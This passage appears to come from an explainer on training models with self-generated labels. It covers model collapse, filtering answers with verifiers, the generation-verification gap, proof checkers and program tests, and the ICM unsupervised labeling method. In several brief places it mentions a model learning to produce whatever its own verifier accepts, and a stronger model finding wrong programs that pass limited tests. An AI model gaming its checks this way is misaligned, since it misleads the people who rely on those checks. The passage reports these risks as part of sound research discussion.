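Self-training can also improve and then decline without any voting. Wu and colleagues show this for linear models that have more weights than fresh real inputs in each round. In these models, each new model keeps only the part of the old one that those inputs reveal.

That loss is useful at first. The first model learned some of the random noise in the original labels. This noise points in no particular direction, so each round removes a large share of it. A real pattern survives much better if it lies along a direction in which the inputs vary a lot, because almost any set of inputs will reveal it. But each round also loses a little of the pattern, and eventually there is hardly any noise left to remove.

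To put numbers on this, suppose the model has twice as many weights as there are inputs per round, and the inputs vary 25 times as much in the direction of the real pattern as in any other. Let the pattern have strength 1 and the noise in the original labels a variance of 4. In Wu and colleagues' formulas, the error after t rounds of self-training then has two parts:

error from lost pattern = 25 · (1 − (25/26)^(t+1))²

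error from noise = half of its previous value + 0.04 · (25/26)^(2t+2)

| Rounds of self-training | Error from lost pattern | Error from noise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 4.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 2.05 | 2.19 |
| 3 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 1.09 |
| 5 | 1.10 | 0.18 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 3.07 | 0.04 | 3.11 |
| 20 | 7.87 | 0.02 | 7.89 |

Three rounds cut the total error by almost three-quarters, but by 20 rounds it is much higher than at the start. If training continued forever, the error would approach 25, the error of a model that always predicts zero.

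The best stopping point depends on the noise and on how the inputs vary. If the original labels in this example had no noise, even one round would make the model worse. If the inputs varied far more along the direction of the pattern than they do here, many more rounds would be safe. If they varied equally in all directions, the error would not follow a U-shaped curve, because the model would lose the pattern and the noise at the same rate.

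This theory applies to labels on real inputs, since each round brings new inputs. But it doesn't cover majority voting, and its exact numbers depend on linear models with normally distributed inputs. The decline also has a different cause from the one in He and colleagues' experiments. In the theory, the model gradually loses what it learned from the original labels, whereas majority voting makes it overconfident in the answers it already gave most often.

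### Model collapse without a single wrong label

He et al. call the fall in accuracy under majority voting "model collapse". The term more often refers to what happens when models train on generated data over many generations, which can occur without any labels.

Suppose we measure the lengths of 100 emails and fit a bell curve to them. We then throw the real lengths away, draw 100 new ones from the curve, fit another curve to those, and repeat. A sample of 100 tends to be slightly less spread out around its own average than the curve it came from. If each new variance is the average squared distance from the sample's mean, its expected value is 99/100 of the previous one. After 100 generations:

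0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The expected variance has fallen to about 37% of the original. This average is pulled up by a few runs with unusually wide curves, and a typical run ends at about 13%. Even at 37%, very long and very short emails would nearly disappear. If the mean stayed in place, the share of emails more than two original standard deviations from it would fall from about 4.6% to 0.1%.

Each generated email has a plausible length, so nobody could find the problem by checking the examples one at a time, because the problem is what the collection is missing. In a mislabeled collection, the real emails are all still there, but some have the wrong label. Correcting the labels would fix that collection but not the shrunken one.

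Shumailov and colleagues (2024) made this problem widely known. *Anchored or Drifting* (2026) summarizes their finding that repeated training on generated data made the rare parts of the original distribution disappear and the models drift toward degenerate versions of it. It also describes an earlier result by Alemohammad and colleagues (2023), who found that quality or variety declines when each generation gets too little fresh real data.

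Critics, including Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), later argued that the severity of collapse in these experiments rests on strong assumptions and may be much lower in realistic training, according to *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026). One important assumption is that each generation's data replaces the last, whereas in practice generated text is usually added to existing data. *Predicting Rare-Mode Collapse in Recursive Generative Training from Single-Generation Calibration* (2026) cites several studies in which keeping the old real and generated data prevented complete collapse, including when bell curves were fitted repeatedly.

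The email lengths show how much this matters. Suppose we keep the original 100 lengths, add 100 generated ones each time, and fit the next curve to the whole collection. By the tenth fit, the newest lengths are only a tenth of the data, so they can do little harm. Working through the expected variance, the jth fit multiplies it by:

1 − 1/(100 · j²)

These factors approach 1 so quickly that their product stays above about 0.98. The expected variance therefore falls by less than 2% over any number of generations, whereas it falls by 63% after 100 generations if we discard the old data.

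This answers the claim that generated data must ruin a model, but it doesn't show that such data improves the model. A curve that keeps 98% of its original variance contains no new information about emails. Nakamura and colleagues trained OLMo-2 models on the models' own output and found no gain, which suggests something similar for language models.

### How much outside data is enough

In some theoretical work, whether a model collapses depends on the share of its training data that comes from outside the loop. *Entropy-Reservoir Bregman Projection* (2025) calls collapse the "inevitable outcome" when a model's connection to an outside source of variety shrinks to zero. Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim (2026), in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators*, are also skeptical that models can improve in a closed loop, but they reject this condition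 as too strong. Outside data can still correct the model completely even if its share shrinks to zero, as long as the share doesn't shrink too fast.

In their simplest model, if a share α of the data in one round comes from outside, the gap between the model and the outside data shrinks by a factor of 1 − α. Suppose the outside share is 1/2 in the first round, 1/3 in the second, 1/4 in the third, and so on. The remaining gap is then:

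1/2 · 2/3 · 3/4 · … = 1/(number of rounds + 1)

After 99 rounds, only 1% of the original gap remains, even though the outside share has fallen to 1%. But if the shares are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, at least half of the original gap always remains. Both sequences of shares approach zero, but the gap closes only in the first case because only those shares add up to infinity.

This calculation leaves out the random error of finite samples, which caused the problem with the email lengths, so it can't be used as a guide to safe training. It does show that the theory doesn't imply a fixed minimum percentage of human data. Zenil and colleagues also count experiments, proof checkers and other independent tests as outside correction, so the outside share needn't consist of human writing or labels.

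### Whether collapse can reach labels on real inputs

In ordinary self-labeling, the variety of the inputs can't shrink as the variety of email lengths did, because the spam filter's 10,000 emails include unusual ones in every round, however the filter labels them. But the variety of the labels can still shrink, and under some conditions it shrinks at exactly the same rate.

Suppose 100 emails look identical to the filter, and ten of them are spam. The filter correctly gives each a 10% chance of being spam. It labels each email at random using that probability, takes the share labeled "spam" as its new estimate, and repeats. The next share might be 12%, then 9%, then 11%. On average it stays at 10%, but if a round ever produces no "spam" labels, the share is zero from then on. Eventually, about nine runs in ten get stuck at zero and the rest at 100%. If p is the share labeled "spam", the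 expected value of p(1 − p), which measures the variety of the labels, falls by 1% per round, to 37% of its original value after 100 rounds.

Most self-training assigns the likelier label instead of drawing labels at random, which makes errors permanent much sooner. A filter that does this marks all 100 emails as "not spam" in the first round, including the ten that are spam, and nothing in the loop will correct those ten labels. With either method, human labels that stay in the training data provide some protection. If they include spam emails from this group, the filter always has some evidence that such emails can be spam.

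*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists drift in self-made labels among the biases that tend to grow over successive rounds. *Silent Collapse in Recursive Learning Systems* (2026) provides some direct evidence, reporting that repeated pseudo-labeling without correction made a model visibly worse and its confidence a poor guide to its accuracy. In experiments where models trained on generated data, the spread of their predictions narrowed well before the usual test scores changed.

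Engineers can measure the spread of a model's predictions without labels, but a narrowing spread is an unreliable early warning on its own because it also occurs when self-training is going well. In He and colleagues' experiments, majority voting reduced the spread faster than training on true labels did, including in the early phase when both versions were improving. An engineer therefore can't tell from the spread alone whether a model is becoming confident about right answers or wrong ones.

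## Checking answers with the model itself or with an outside procedure

The only way to tell whether a model is becoming confident about right answers or wrong ones is to check the answers. Checking them before training can also improve the labels, because the wrong answers that are caught never enter the training set. The model writes several answers to each question, a verifier accepts or rejects each one, and the model trains only on the accepted answers. Because the verifier judges each answer separately, it can accept a right answer that the model gives only once in fifty attempts, which a majority vote would almost never pick.

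### The arithmetic of a filter

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers and 20% of them are right. A verifier accepts 90% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, so it keeps 180 right answers and 80 wrong ones. The share of right labels rises from 20% to 69%. In general:

share of kept labels that are right = p · a / (p · a + (1 − p) · b)

Here p is the share of answers that are right before filtering, a is the share of right answers the verifier accepts, and b is the share of wrong answers it accepts.

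If the same verifier checks 1,000 answers to harder questions, of which only 2% are right, it keeps 18 right answers and 98 wrong ones, so only about 16% of the kept labels are right. Its error rates are the same as before, but there are now so many wrong answers that the 10% it accepts outnumber the right ones. To get back to 69%, it would have to accept less than 1% of the wrong answers.

An engineer therefore can't assume a verifier that does well on easy questions will also produce good labels for hard ones, where new labels would be most useful. If we pool the two batches, the filter keeps 198 right answers, 180 of them to the easier questions.

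### The generation-verification gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the benefit of filtering into a quantity that researchers can measure before any training takes place. Let J(f) be the average score of model f's answers, such as the share that are right. With g as the verifier, the generation-verification gap is:

gap(f, g) = J(f's answers after filtering or reweighting by g) − J(f)

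When the model judges its own answers, f and g are the same. If all the questions in each batch are alike, the verifier above has a gap of 49 points on the easier questions and about 14 on the harder ones. The gap is positive whenever the verifier is more likely to accept a right answer to a question than a wrong one.

Song and colleagues also define a relative gap, which divides the improvement on each question by the room for improvement. The easier batch rose by 49 of a possible 80 points, a relative gap of about 0.61, while the harder batch rose by 14 of a possible 98, a relative gap of 0.14.

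To measure the gap in real models, they drew 128 answers to each question from a model and had the same model judge every answer. One method used the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model wrote out its reasons before giving a verdict or a score. On two sets of mathematics problems, one at grade-school level and one from competitions, medium and large models always had a positive gap when they wrote out their reasons, and the relative gap grew with the amount of computation used in the model's early training. The smallest models had no gap with nearly every method, even though they solved some of the problems.

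The gaps were much smaller than in the invented example. For Qwen2-72B, the largest model in its family, each of the three methods compared gave 2.1 to 2.5 points on its own. Keeping only the answers that passed all three gave 3.65 points.

Qwen2-72B answered 41% of 3,610 trivia questions correctly, and filtering its answers by its own judgment added less than 0.3 points. This makes sense, because a model that hasn't learned who won a match has little basis for judging its own guess.

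Anyone can check a completed 4 × 4 Sudoku grid by looking for repeated numbers, yet only models with around 70 billion parameters gained noticeably from checking and filtering their own answers. Qwen2-72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and filtering added 17 percentage points. The 7-billion-parameter version solved 2.1% and gained nothing. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training text contains plenty of checked mathematics but very little checked Sudoku. So even when a problem is easier to check than to solve, a particular model may not be able to check it.

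When the loop was repeated on grade-school mathematics, the gap also fell close to zero within two or three rounds, and this took about as long for a model with 7 billion parameters as for one with 72 billion. The filter formula seems to predict otherwise because it assumes the verifier makes fresh mistakes in every round. Under that assumption, if a model learned to be right 69% of the time, a second pass through the same filter would give labels that were 95% right. If the verifier instead accepts the same wrong answers each time, the second round removes hardly any of them.

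### A model that filters its own solutions

Lee and Liang (2026), in *Self-Verified Distillation*, built a full training method on this kind of filter. They took about 88,000 questions in mathematics, science and programming and threw away the answers that came with them. For each question, a Qwen3 model wrote eight solutions. The same model then put each solution through three checks:

- It read the solution alone, guessed what question it answered, and compared that with the real question. This can catch a solution to 17 × 24 when the question was 17 × 23.
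- It looked for factual, arithmetic and logical errors.
- It judged whether the solution was complete and correct.

The model repeated each check five times, and a solution had to pass every time. Lee and Liang trained the model on the first accepted solution to each question. They also trained a version on unfiltered solutions for comparison. These are the results for the model with 4 billion parameters, as the percentage of single attempts that were correct:

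| Test | Before training | Unfiltered solutions | Self-verified solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 (mathematics) | 59.3 | 62.3 | 69.3 |
| Harvard-MIT tournament 2025 (mathematics) | 39.3 | 41.0 | 46.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 50.8 | 56.1 | 60.4 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 8.5 | 9.7 | 10.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (programming) | 45.1 | 43.0 | 49.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 37.5 | 36.4 | 41.9 |

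The gain in mathematics averages 8.4 points across the two tests (the abstract's figure of 16.7 is the sum of the two gains). In programming, the model improved with the filter but got worse without it, while in mathematics and science it improved even without the filter. A simpler filter that checked only whether a solution was correct, also five times, gave an average gain of 4.9 points in mathematics, so the form of the check matters too.

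The result for unfiltered programs is puzzling, because Zhang and colleagues at Apple had improved Qwen3 models by training them on unchecked programs. Different sampling settings may explain the discrepancy. Zhang and colleagues mostly sampled at temperatures above 1, with a tight cutoff on unlikely tokens for some models, whereas Lee and Liang sampled at 0.8 with a looser cutoff.

The largest gain deserves some suspicion. With eight solutions, the AIME score was 61.0 with one or three repetitions of each check, slightly below the score from unfiltered training, and 69.3 with five. The AIME has 30 problems a year, so the difference is about two and a half problems, averaged over ten runs. Stricter checking probably helps, since the results in mathematics and programming mostly support this, but the fourth and fifth repetitions seem unlikely to have produced such a large gain by themselves.

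Lee and Liang describe the method as using no ground-truth solutions. This is true of the training labels, but they used other tests with known answers to decide which checkpoint to keep. They also warn that the model may accept wrong solutions, reinforce systematic mistakes, learn to produce whatever its own verifier accepts, or become more confident in flawed reasoning. They trained on only one round of filtered solutions, so the experiment can't show whether these problems would build up over more rounds.

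An engineer could also skip the training and run the same checks on every new question. This takes up to 168 calls to the model per question, 8 to write the solutions and 160 to check them. The 4-billion-parameter model scored 68.0 and 45.3 on the two mathematics tests this way, about the same as the trained model scored with one call.

### Why recognizing a fact isn't enough

Self-checking did not seem to work for trivia in Song and colleagues' experiment, but Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, found a gap between recognizing and producing correct answers to factual questions. They trained eight models on invented facts, such as "Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease". At intervals they asked each model either to name the cure or to judge whether a given remedy was the cure. The models learned to recognize the right answer before they could produce it,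 and they could still recognize it for longer after training moved on to unrelated facts.

The two results conflict less than they seem to. In the experiment with invented facts, the researchers supplied the answers to be judged, so the right answer was always among them. In self-labeling, the model writes the answers itself, so if it can recognize "Hoibalbali" but never writes it, a filter has no correct answer to keep. The gap between recognizing an answer and producing it also tends to close as a model sees a fact more often. The gap is therefore most likely to appear on facts the model has seen only a few times, and a large collection of ordinary trivia may contain few of those.

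Davidson and colleagues found another problem when they rewrote the training sentences to give a disease a new cure and continued training. The models began naming the new cure but still accepted the old one. This could matter for self-labeling, where the labels often come from an earlier version of the model. The newer version might approve the earlier version's outdated answers because nothing in its training had marked them as wrong.

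### Where checking is as easy as arithmetic

A model is more likely to check its own answers correctly when the check is a short calculation. He et al. tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 make 46 as 3 × 7 + 25. The player has to search for that expression but can check it with one multiplication and one addition. He et al. used reinforcement learning to train small Qwen3 models on 4,000 puzzles, with each model's own verdict on its solutions as the reward.

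The models solved more new puzzles than they did when rewarded for confidence. Around the 200th update, they were earning rewards for wrong expressions and the verdicts became less accurate. Accuracy then recovered, and the share of correct solutions continued to rise. A version of the model already trained to follow instructions rose from just above 60% to over 80%. It also worked with both checking prompts the researchers tried, while the version without that training worked with only one.

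He et al. class a model's checks of its own puzzle answers as an external reward, because checking an answer to the puzzle is easier than solving it. But the model can still get arithmetic such as 3 × 7 + 25 wrong. A calculator would have avoided such errors and used less computation.

### Programs, proof checkers and simulators

When an outside procedure never accepts a wrong answer, b in the filter formula is zero and every kept label is correct. For example, multiplying 89 by 97 shows whether they are factors of 8,633, so a filter that checks factors by multiplication keeps only correct labels, whether the model finds the factors 20% of the time or 2%. On harder problems the model needs more attempts for each correct answer, but the kept labels are just as accurate.

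He and colleagues list several outside procedures for checking answers. An interpreter can run a program against tests. For an integral, software can compare numerical values at a set of points, which is much easier than finding the formula. A proof checker such as Lean can check a formal proof in seconds, although a mathematician may have needed years to find it. They argue that such procedures remain just as reliable when the model improves. This is right for a proof checker but less certain for a limited set of software tests, since a stronger model may also be better at finding a wrong program that passes them.

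Simulators can correct labels as well as reject them. Gillman, Freeman and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Correcting Self-Consuming Loops for Generative Model Training*, repeatedly trained a model of human movement on a mixture of real movements and its own output. After 50 rounds, its figures no longer followed the written instructions or the laws of physics. When a physics simulator corrected each generated movement before the model trained on it, the model continued to produce good movements, even with as many generated examples as real ones. The real movements stayed in the training data, so the simulator wasn't the only source of outside information.

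### What a verifier's mistakes cost

Real procedures vary in strictness, and Zhou, Jiang and colleagues measured how much this matters in *The Verifier is the Curriculum* (2026). They trained Qwen3-14B on 111 complete video games, then had it write new ones from short descriptions. In genres it hadn't trained on, 8.8% of its games started without an error. They added the model's own games that started without an error to the training set, retrained it, and repeated the process. The share rose to 13.6% after one round, 30.9% after two and 42.2% after three.

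They then replaced the strict check with a lenient one, which only required the game engine to open the project and quit. It accepted 887 of 888 games, of which only 73 passed the strict check. In the first round with the strict check, the model had trained on 67 of its own games. When the researchers used the lenient check to choose 67 games, 54 of them were broken. The model trained on those games produced games that started cleanly 8.6% of the time, so the entire gain from the first round disappeared.

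For a finer measurement, Zhou and colleagues used short programming problems with tests. They kept the number of training programs at 1,300 and varied only the share that passed every test.

| Share of training programs that pass | Gain on new problems (points) | Gain if proportional to the share |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| 87.5% | 6.3 | 6.5 |
| 75% | 5.4 | 5.5 |
| 50% | 3.6 | 3.7 |
| 25% | 1.9 | 1.8 |

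The gain is almost exactly proportional to the share of correct programs. If the same held for the filter example, labels that were 69% right would bring about 5.1 of the possible 7.4 points, and labels that were 16% right would bring little more than 1, though 16% is below the tested range.

This suggests that wrong labels mostly take up space in the training data rather than harm the model. In a related experiment, training only on programs that failed at least one test left single-attempt accuracy unchanged, but the share of problems the model could solve at least once in eight attempts fell by 3.2 points. Training on programs that passed at least half the tests, but not all of them, raised accuracy by 2.1 points.

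Rejecting correct programs had almost no effect on accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues hid three-quarters of the correct programs for every problem and filled the training set from the rest, accuracy changed by 0.03 points. Replacing a quarter of the correct programs with wrong ones lowered it by 1.6 points. A filter should therefore reject doubtful answers when there are plenty of candidates.

This advice doesn't apply to reinforcement learning. A filter that rejects a correct program leaves it out of the training data, but a reward of zero teaches the model to avoid it. When Zhou and colleagues gave a quarter of the correct programs a reward of zero, the model's programs scored 0.61 on the true tests at the end of training, compared with 0.70 when the rewards were accurate. On new problems, the results were too noisy to show which kind of mistake does more harm.

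Drawing more programs didn't make up for a weak filter. Drawing 32 programs per problem instead of 8 added 1.6 points when the filter required every test to pass. When the filter accepted partly correct programs, the extra programs added 0.3 points, which could have been chance.

### Training with neither human labels nor the model's opinion

Absolute Zero, a 2025 method by Zhao and colleagues, gets correct answers by running programs, as in Schröder's Lua experiment, and its only reward comes from tests. According to He and colleagues, it needs no human-labeled problems or human-written solutions. It therefore relies on neither human labels nor the model's own opinion, the two options usually considered in the circularity argument.

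Suppose a model writes a program that reverses a list and doubles every number, and picks [1, 2, 3] as the input. The interpreter runs it and returns [6, 4, 2]. The model then has to work out the result without running the program. If it skips the reversal, it may answer [2, 4, 6] in 60 of 64 attempts. A majority vote would then make [2, 4, 6] the label. Checking against the interpreter's output would mark all 60 attempts wrong and reward any that gave [6, 4, 2].

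AlphaProof, a system that Hubert and colleagues described in a 2025 paper, did something similar for mathematics. It trained on millions of problems that software had translated into formal language. When the model writes a proof for one of these problems, a proof checker accepts it only if every step follows from the rules. The proof is a label that the model wrote and no person checked, but the model's confidence does not affect whether it passes.

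These methods contradict two premises of the circularity argument, because an interpreter or a proof checker can catch the model's wrong answers, and the model's opinion doesn't determine which answers are wrong. Both tools provide an external signal without anyone labeling examples.

Outside procedures can still miss errors made before the check begins. Suppose the problem is to find the largest number with some property, but its formal translation only requires a proof that 12 has the property. A proof checker will accept a valid proof of that statement even if the proof never addresses whether a larger number has the property. The model can still learn from this proof, because every step is sound, but it hasn't solved the original problem. Someone has to compare the translation with the intended problem.

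### Tests that reject correct solutions

People wrote the interpreter and the proof checker's rules, and usually the tests too. Tests for large software are especially hard to get right. SWE-bench Verified is a set of tasks in which a model has to fix problems in real software, and a fix counts as correct if it passes the tests. OpenAI created it because some tasks in the original set were impossible to complete. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, describes an audit of the 27.6% of tasks that models often failed. At least 59.4% of those tasks, or 16% of the whole set, had tests that rejected working solutions.

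OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, another widely used set, are broken.

OpenAI was auditing tests that measure models, but engineers use the same kind of test to choose training examples and assign rewards. Zhou and colleagues found that rejecting correct solutions did little harm, but this is only partly reassuring because every problem in their experiment kept some of its correct programs. A test that requires the exact wording of an error message the task never specified will reject nearly every good solution, so filtering will remove the problem from the training data altogether. In reinforcement learning, such a test could even train the model to avoid a correct approach.

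### Work that no procedure can check

Davidson and colleagues distinguish between gaps in computation, facts and taste. Outside procedures work best for computation, because a program can check a sum, a Sudoku grid or a formal proof from the text alone. Last week's lottery numbers can't be worked out from the question, so checking them requires a record from someone who watched the draw. Once such facts are in an accurate, up-to-date database, a program can check any number of answers against it. Other answers depend on future events. For example, whether a treatment plan was a good one may become clear only after several years, which is too late for filtering this month's labels.

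No program can settle questions of taste or personal wishes, such as whether a summary is clear, an apology sounds sincere or a reader wanted a newsletter. Experts can write rubrics for some of these questions, but a person or a model has to apply them.

Many tasks mix these kinds of questions, so a procedure may check only the easiest part. A game engine can check whether a game starts, but not whether it is the game someone asked for. Zhou and colleagues compared the games with their descriptions using a separate judge that played no part in training. After three rounds, about 42% of the games started cleanly, but only about 14% both started and matched the description.

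## Who decides what a correct label is

Whether a game matches its description depends on what the person who wrote the description had in mind. The "no standard of correctness" objection is about tasks like this. Perfect consistency doesn't answer the objection, because a model can apply the same wrong standard to every example.

Without human labels, a spam filter could divide 10,000 emails into two distinct groups, but it would have no basis for choosing which one to call "spam", because swapping the names doesn't change which emails resemble one another. Someone who knows what "spam" means has to name the groups.

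Researchers face the same problem when they look for truth inside a language model. Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a 2022 method by Burns and colleagues, looks for a pattern in a model's internal activity that gives a claim and its denial opposite scores, but a high score could mean either "true" or "false". Wen, Ankner and colleagues tested CCS in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) by checking both readings against the known answers and reporting the better one.

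### How few labels the naming takes

Castelli and Cover worked out in 1995 how quickly human labels settle the names. *Improvability Through Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), a survey of the theory, sets out their assumptions. Each class has its own distribution of features, and the unlabeled data is a mixture of the two distributions. Only one pair of distributions could have produced that mixture, and the program has seen enough unlabeled data to identify the pair exactly. It then only has to choose between two ways of naming them. With n labeled examples, the extra error from possibly choosing wrongly shrinks at roughly this rate:

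(2 · √(η(1 − η)) · ∫ √(f₁(x) · f₂(x)) dx)^n

Here η is the share of emails that are spam, and f₁ and f₂ are the distributions for spam and genuine email. The integral measures how much the two overlap, from 0 if they have no values in common to 1 if they are identical.

In the earlier example, the bell curves for genuine emails and spam are centered on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. They overlap with no gap between them, but a program built to fit two bell curves can still locate them from the shape of the combined data. If the groups are the same size, the expression in brackets is about 0.61, so every further label cuts the bound by almost 40%. The exact chance of picking the wrong names is 16% after one random label, 2.3% after four and about 0.1% after nine. Swapping the names would raise the best filter's error rate from 16% to 84%.

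Under strong assumptions, naming K classes takes on the order of K log K labels, according to *Sample Complexity of Nonparametric Semi-Supervised Learning* (2018). The logarithm appears because randomly chosen examples often belong to classes that already have a name. With ten equally common classes, it takes about 29 random labels on average to see each class once, and with a thousand it takes about 7,500. A person who could pick one example from each group would need only a thousand labels for the thousand classes.

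These numbers are tiny compared with most training sets, but they depend on assumptions, including unlimited unlabeled data. *Semi-Supervised Learning* (2020) recounts a 1996 follow-up in which Castelli and Cover assumed that the program knows the two distributions but not their names or proportions. The error still falls exponentially with n if the number of unlabeled examples grows faster than eⁿ. This condition doesn't give the exact number needed for a given n, but e¹⁰ is about 22,000 and e²⁰ is about 485 million, so the requirement quickly becomes unrealistic.

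The groups also have to be fairly pure. If 90% of a group is spam, labeling three random examples and taking the majority gives the group the correct name 97% of the time. If only 51% is spam, reaching 95% takes about 6,800 labels from that group alone.

The groups also have to be the ones people care about, as the cluster assumption requires. Emails might divide as neatly by language as by whether the recipient wanted them. If the system grouped them by language, a few labels would lead it to mark emails in one of the languages as spam.

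### Labels that predict one another

A language model has an advantage over the spam filter because it was trained on a great deal of text in which people use words like "true" and "helpful". Wen and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, used this advantage to label data without human labels. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), looks for a set of labels that make sense together according to a pretrained model, which has only learned to predict text.

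It scores a whole set of labels at once. One part of the score is mutual predictability. The model sees all the labeled examples except one, with their labels, and has to predict the missing label. The method repeats this for every example and adds up the results:

mutual predictability = Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other examples and their labels)

The other part is logical consistency, which counts pairs of labels that can't both be right. Two different answers to the same sum can't both be true, and if response A is better than response B, then B isn't better than A. The full score is:

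score = α · (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

Wen and colleagues illustrate the idea with four claims: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that honesty is more harmless than lying, that cheating on software tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of that. The table compares three ways to label them, using invented probabilities and an α of 50, the value with which the researchers started. (The formula counts each contradictory pair twice, once in each order.)

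| Labels | Probability of each label, given the others | Contradictions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty and correct code are more harmless | 0.90 | 0 | −21 |
| Lying and cheating are more harmless | 0.60 | 0 | −102 |
| All four claims are true | 0.95 | 4 | −14 |

The second set of labels is as consistent as the first. It scores worse only because the model has already learned from human writing what "harmless" usually means. This solves the naming problem before the method starts.

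The third set shows why a penalty for contradictions isn't enough. If every label so far is "true", the next one is easy to predict, and with these numbers this absurd labeling gets the best score. Wen and colleagues found that maximizing the score still left many contradictions, so the method also repairs them directly.

### The search for the best labels

A set of 2,560 true-or-false examples has 2²⁵⁶⁰ possible labelings, far too many to try. ICM therefore builds up its labels gradually:

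1. It labels a few examples at random, typically eight, and repairs any contradictions among them.
2. It picks another example, favoring unlabeled ones with a logical connection to those it has labeled. It can also return to an example it labeled earlier.
3. It gives that example the label the model finds most probable in light of the others.
4. If the new label contradicts an old one, it tries each consistent combination for the two examples and keeps the one with the best score.
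5. It accepts the change if the total score rises. If the score falls by an amount d, it accepts the change with probability e^(−d/T), where T becomes smaller as the search goes on.

With the researchers' settings, the search accepts a change that lowers the score by 5 about 61% of the time at the first step and about 2% at the thousandth. It can therefore recover from a poor start early on. Even when all eight initial labels were wrong, accuracy on one test dropped only moderately. The method took two to four steps per example on average.

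### What the labels were worth

Wen and colleagues tried ICM on three main tasks. In GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, the model judged whether a solution was correct. In TruthfulQA, it judged answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In Alpaca, it judged which of two responses to a user was more helpful and harmless. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 models on these labels and compared them with models fine-tuned on other labels. The figures are percentages of correct judgments on new examples.

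| Task | ICM labels | Reference labels | Labels from GPT-4o | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0 | 78.1 | 75.1 | 67.0 |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9 | 92.0 | 81.9 | 63.0 |
| Alpaca | 68.0 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 53.0 |

The reference labels for the first two tasks are the known answers, so the method came within about a point of training on the correct answers. For Alpaca, each reference label is one person's opinion, and the model did better with its own labels than with those.

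People also supplied the standard for the test behind that last result. Four people judged each test pair, and the majority opinion counted as correct. The model trained on its own labels agreed with that majority somewhat more often than the model trained on the opinions of single annotators, so it was better at predicting what people in general prefer. That skill is useful, but it doesn't give the model a standard independent of human judgment.

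In another task, the model had to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. The bloggers had stated their own gender, so the correct labels didn't depend on anyone's opinion. ICM reached about 80% accuracy, as good as training on the true labels, while the human annotators got around 60%. The model's labels can clearly be better than people's when the answer is a matter of fact and people are bad at guessing it.

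### An assistant trained without human preference labels

The most ambitious test used Claude 4 Sonnet, one of Anthropic's commercial models. Wen and colleagues gave the pretrained version of the model 5,000 pairs of responses and the one-line description "Output A is more helpful, harmless, and honest than Output B". The model labeled the pairs using a variant of ICM for long texts, in which it trains on part of the data, relabels the rest, and repeats. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and used it to train an assistant by reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a second assistant the same way with Anthropic's own high-quality human labels.

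The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one without human preference labels did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding. The researchers suspect that the human labels were particularly good for tasks with clear right answers.

A reward model based on Claude 4 Opus, which Anthropic used in production, gave the scores. If the reward model learned from human preferences, as such models usually do, the comparison shows that the assistant met a human standard without seeing labels that expressed it, but can't show that the assistant didn't need that standard.

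The reward models also differed more than the assistants did. On a standard test, the reward model trained on 5,000 ICM labels got 79% right, which was 6 points more than one trained on 512 human labels but less than one trained on 5,000 human labels. This last gap was largest on two especially hard parts of the test, one on chat and one on mathematics, where most of the reward models were close to guessing but the one trained on 5,000 human labels got 66%.

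### How much of the credit belongs to the method

Methods that use much less compute can achieve some of ICM's gains. In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested such methods on the same tasks in *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques*. The first method, putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt, closed 53% to 93% of the gap between using no examples and using many correctly labeled ones. Random labels contain no information about the right answers, so the examples must have helped by showing the model what kind of question it faced and what form the answer should take.

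They then added two steps from ICM, using the model's predictions as examples for the next round and removing contradictions. Together these closed 83% to 100% of the gap. With fine-tuning, a similar procedure closed 91% to 99%.

The result depended on the amount of data. The original experiments used about 2,000 training examples. When Shrivastava and colleagues used about 30,000, accuracy with true labels rose by around 10 points, but accuracy with their methods rose less or not at all, and some runs collapsed to 50–55%, hardly better than guessing. They think training on a small set mostly brings out what the model has already learned, while training on a large one also adds to that. They didn't test ICM at the larger size.

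They had trouble reproducing ICM itself. On Alpaca, their run reached about 75% correct labels, then fell to about 46% before finishing a batch of 256 examples. An engineer without true labels wouldn't have known when to stop the run.

They also found true labels hidden in how the method handles TruthfulQA. Wen and colleagues describe the consistency rule for this task as "two different answers cannot both be true". In practice, the rule grouped the answers to each question by whether they were actually true, which requires the answer key, and made each group share a label. One question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host its country's government, and London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg are all in the same group. A model that labels London false must then label the other three false, even if it could not have judged Saint Petersburg on its own.

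It is unclear how much this inflated the TruthfulQA score. Wen and colleagues found that accuracy dropped only moderately when they removed the rule, so the leak probably doesn't explain most of the result. Still, it shows that label information can enter an experiment through parts of the setup that nobody thinks of as labels.

### Poems about the sun

Wen and colleagues also designed a task that ICM was bound to fail. They imagined someone who loves poems about the sun. A model generated pairs of poems in which only one contained the word "sun", and that poem always counted as the better one. The task was described only as judging which poem was better. ICM did no better than chance.

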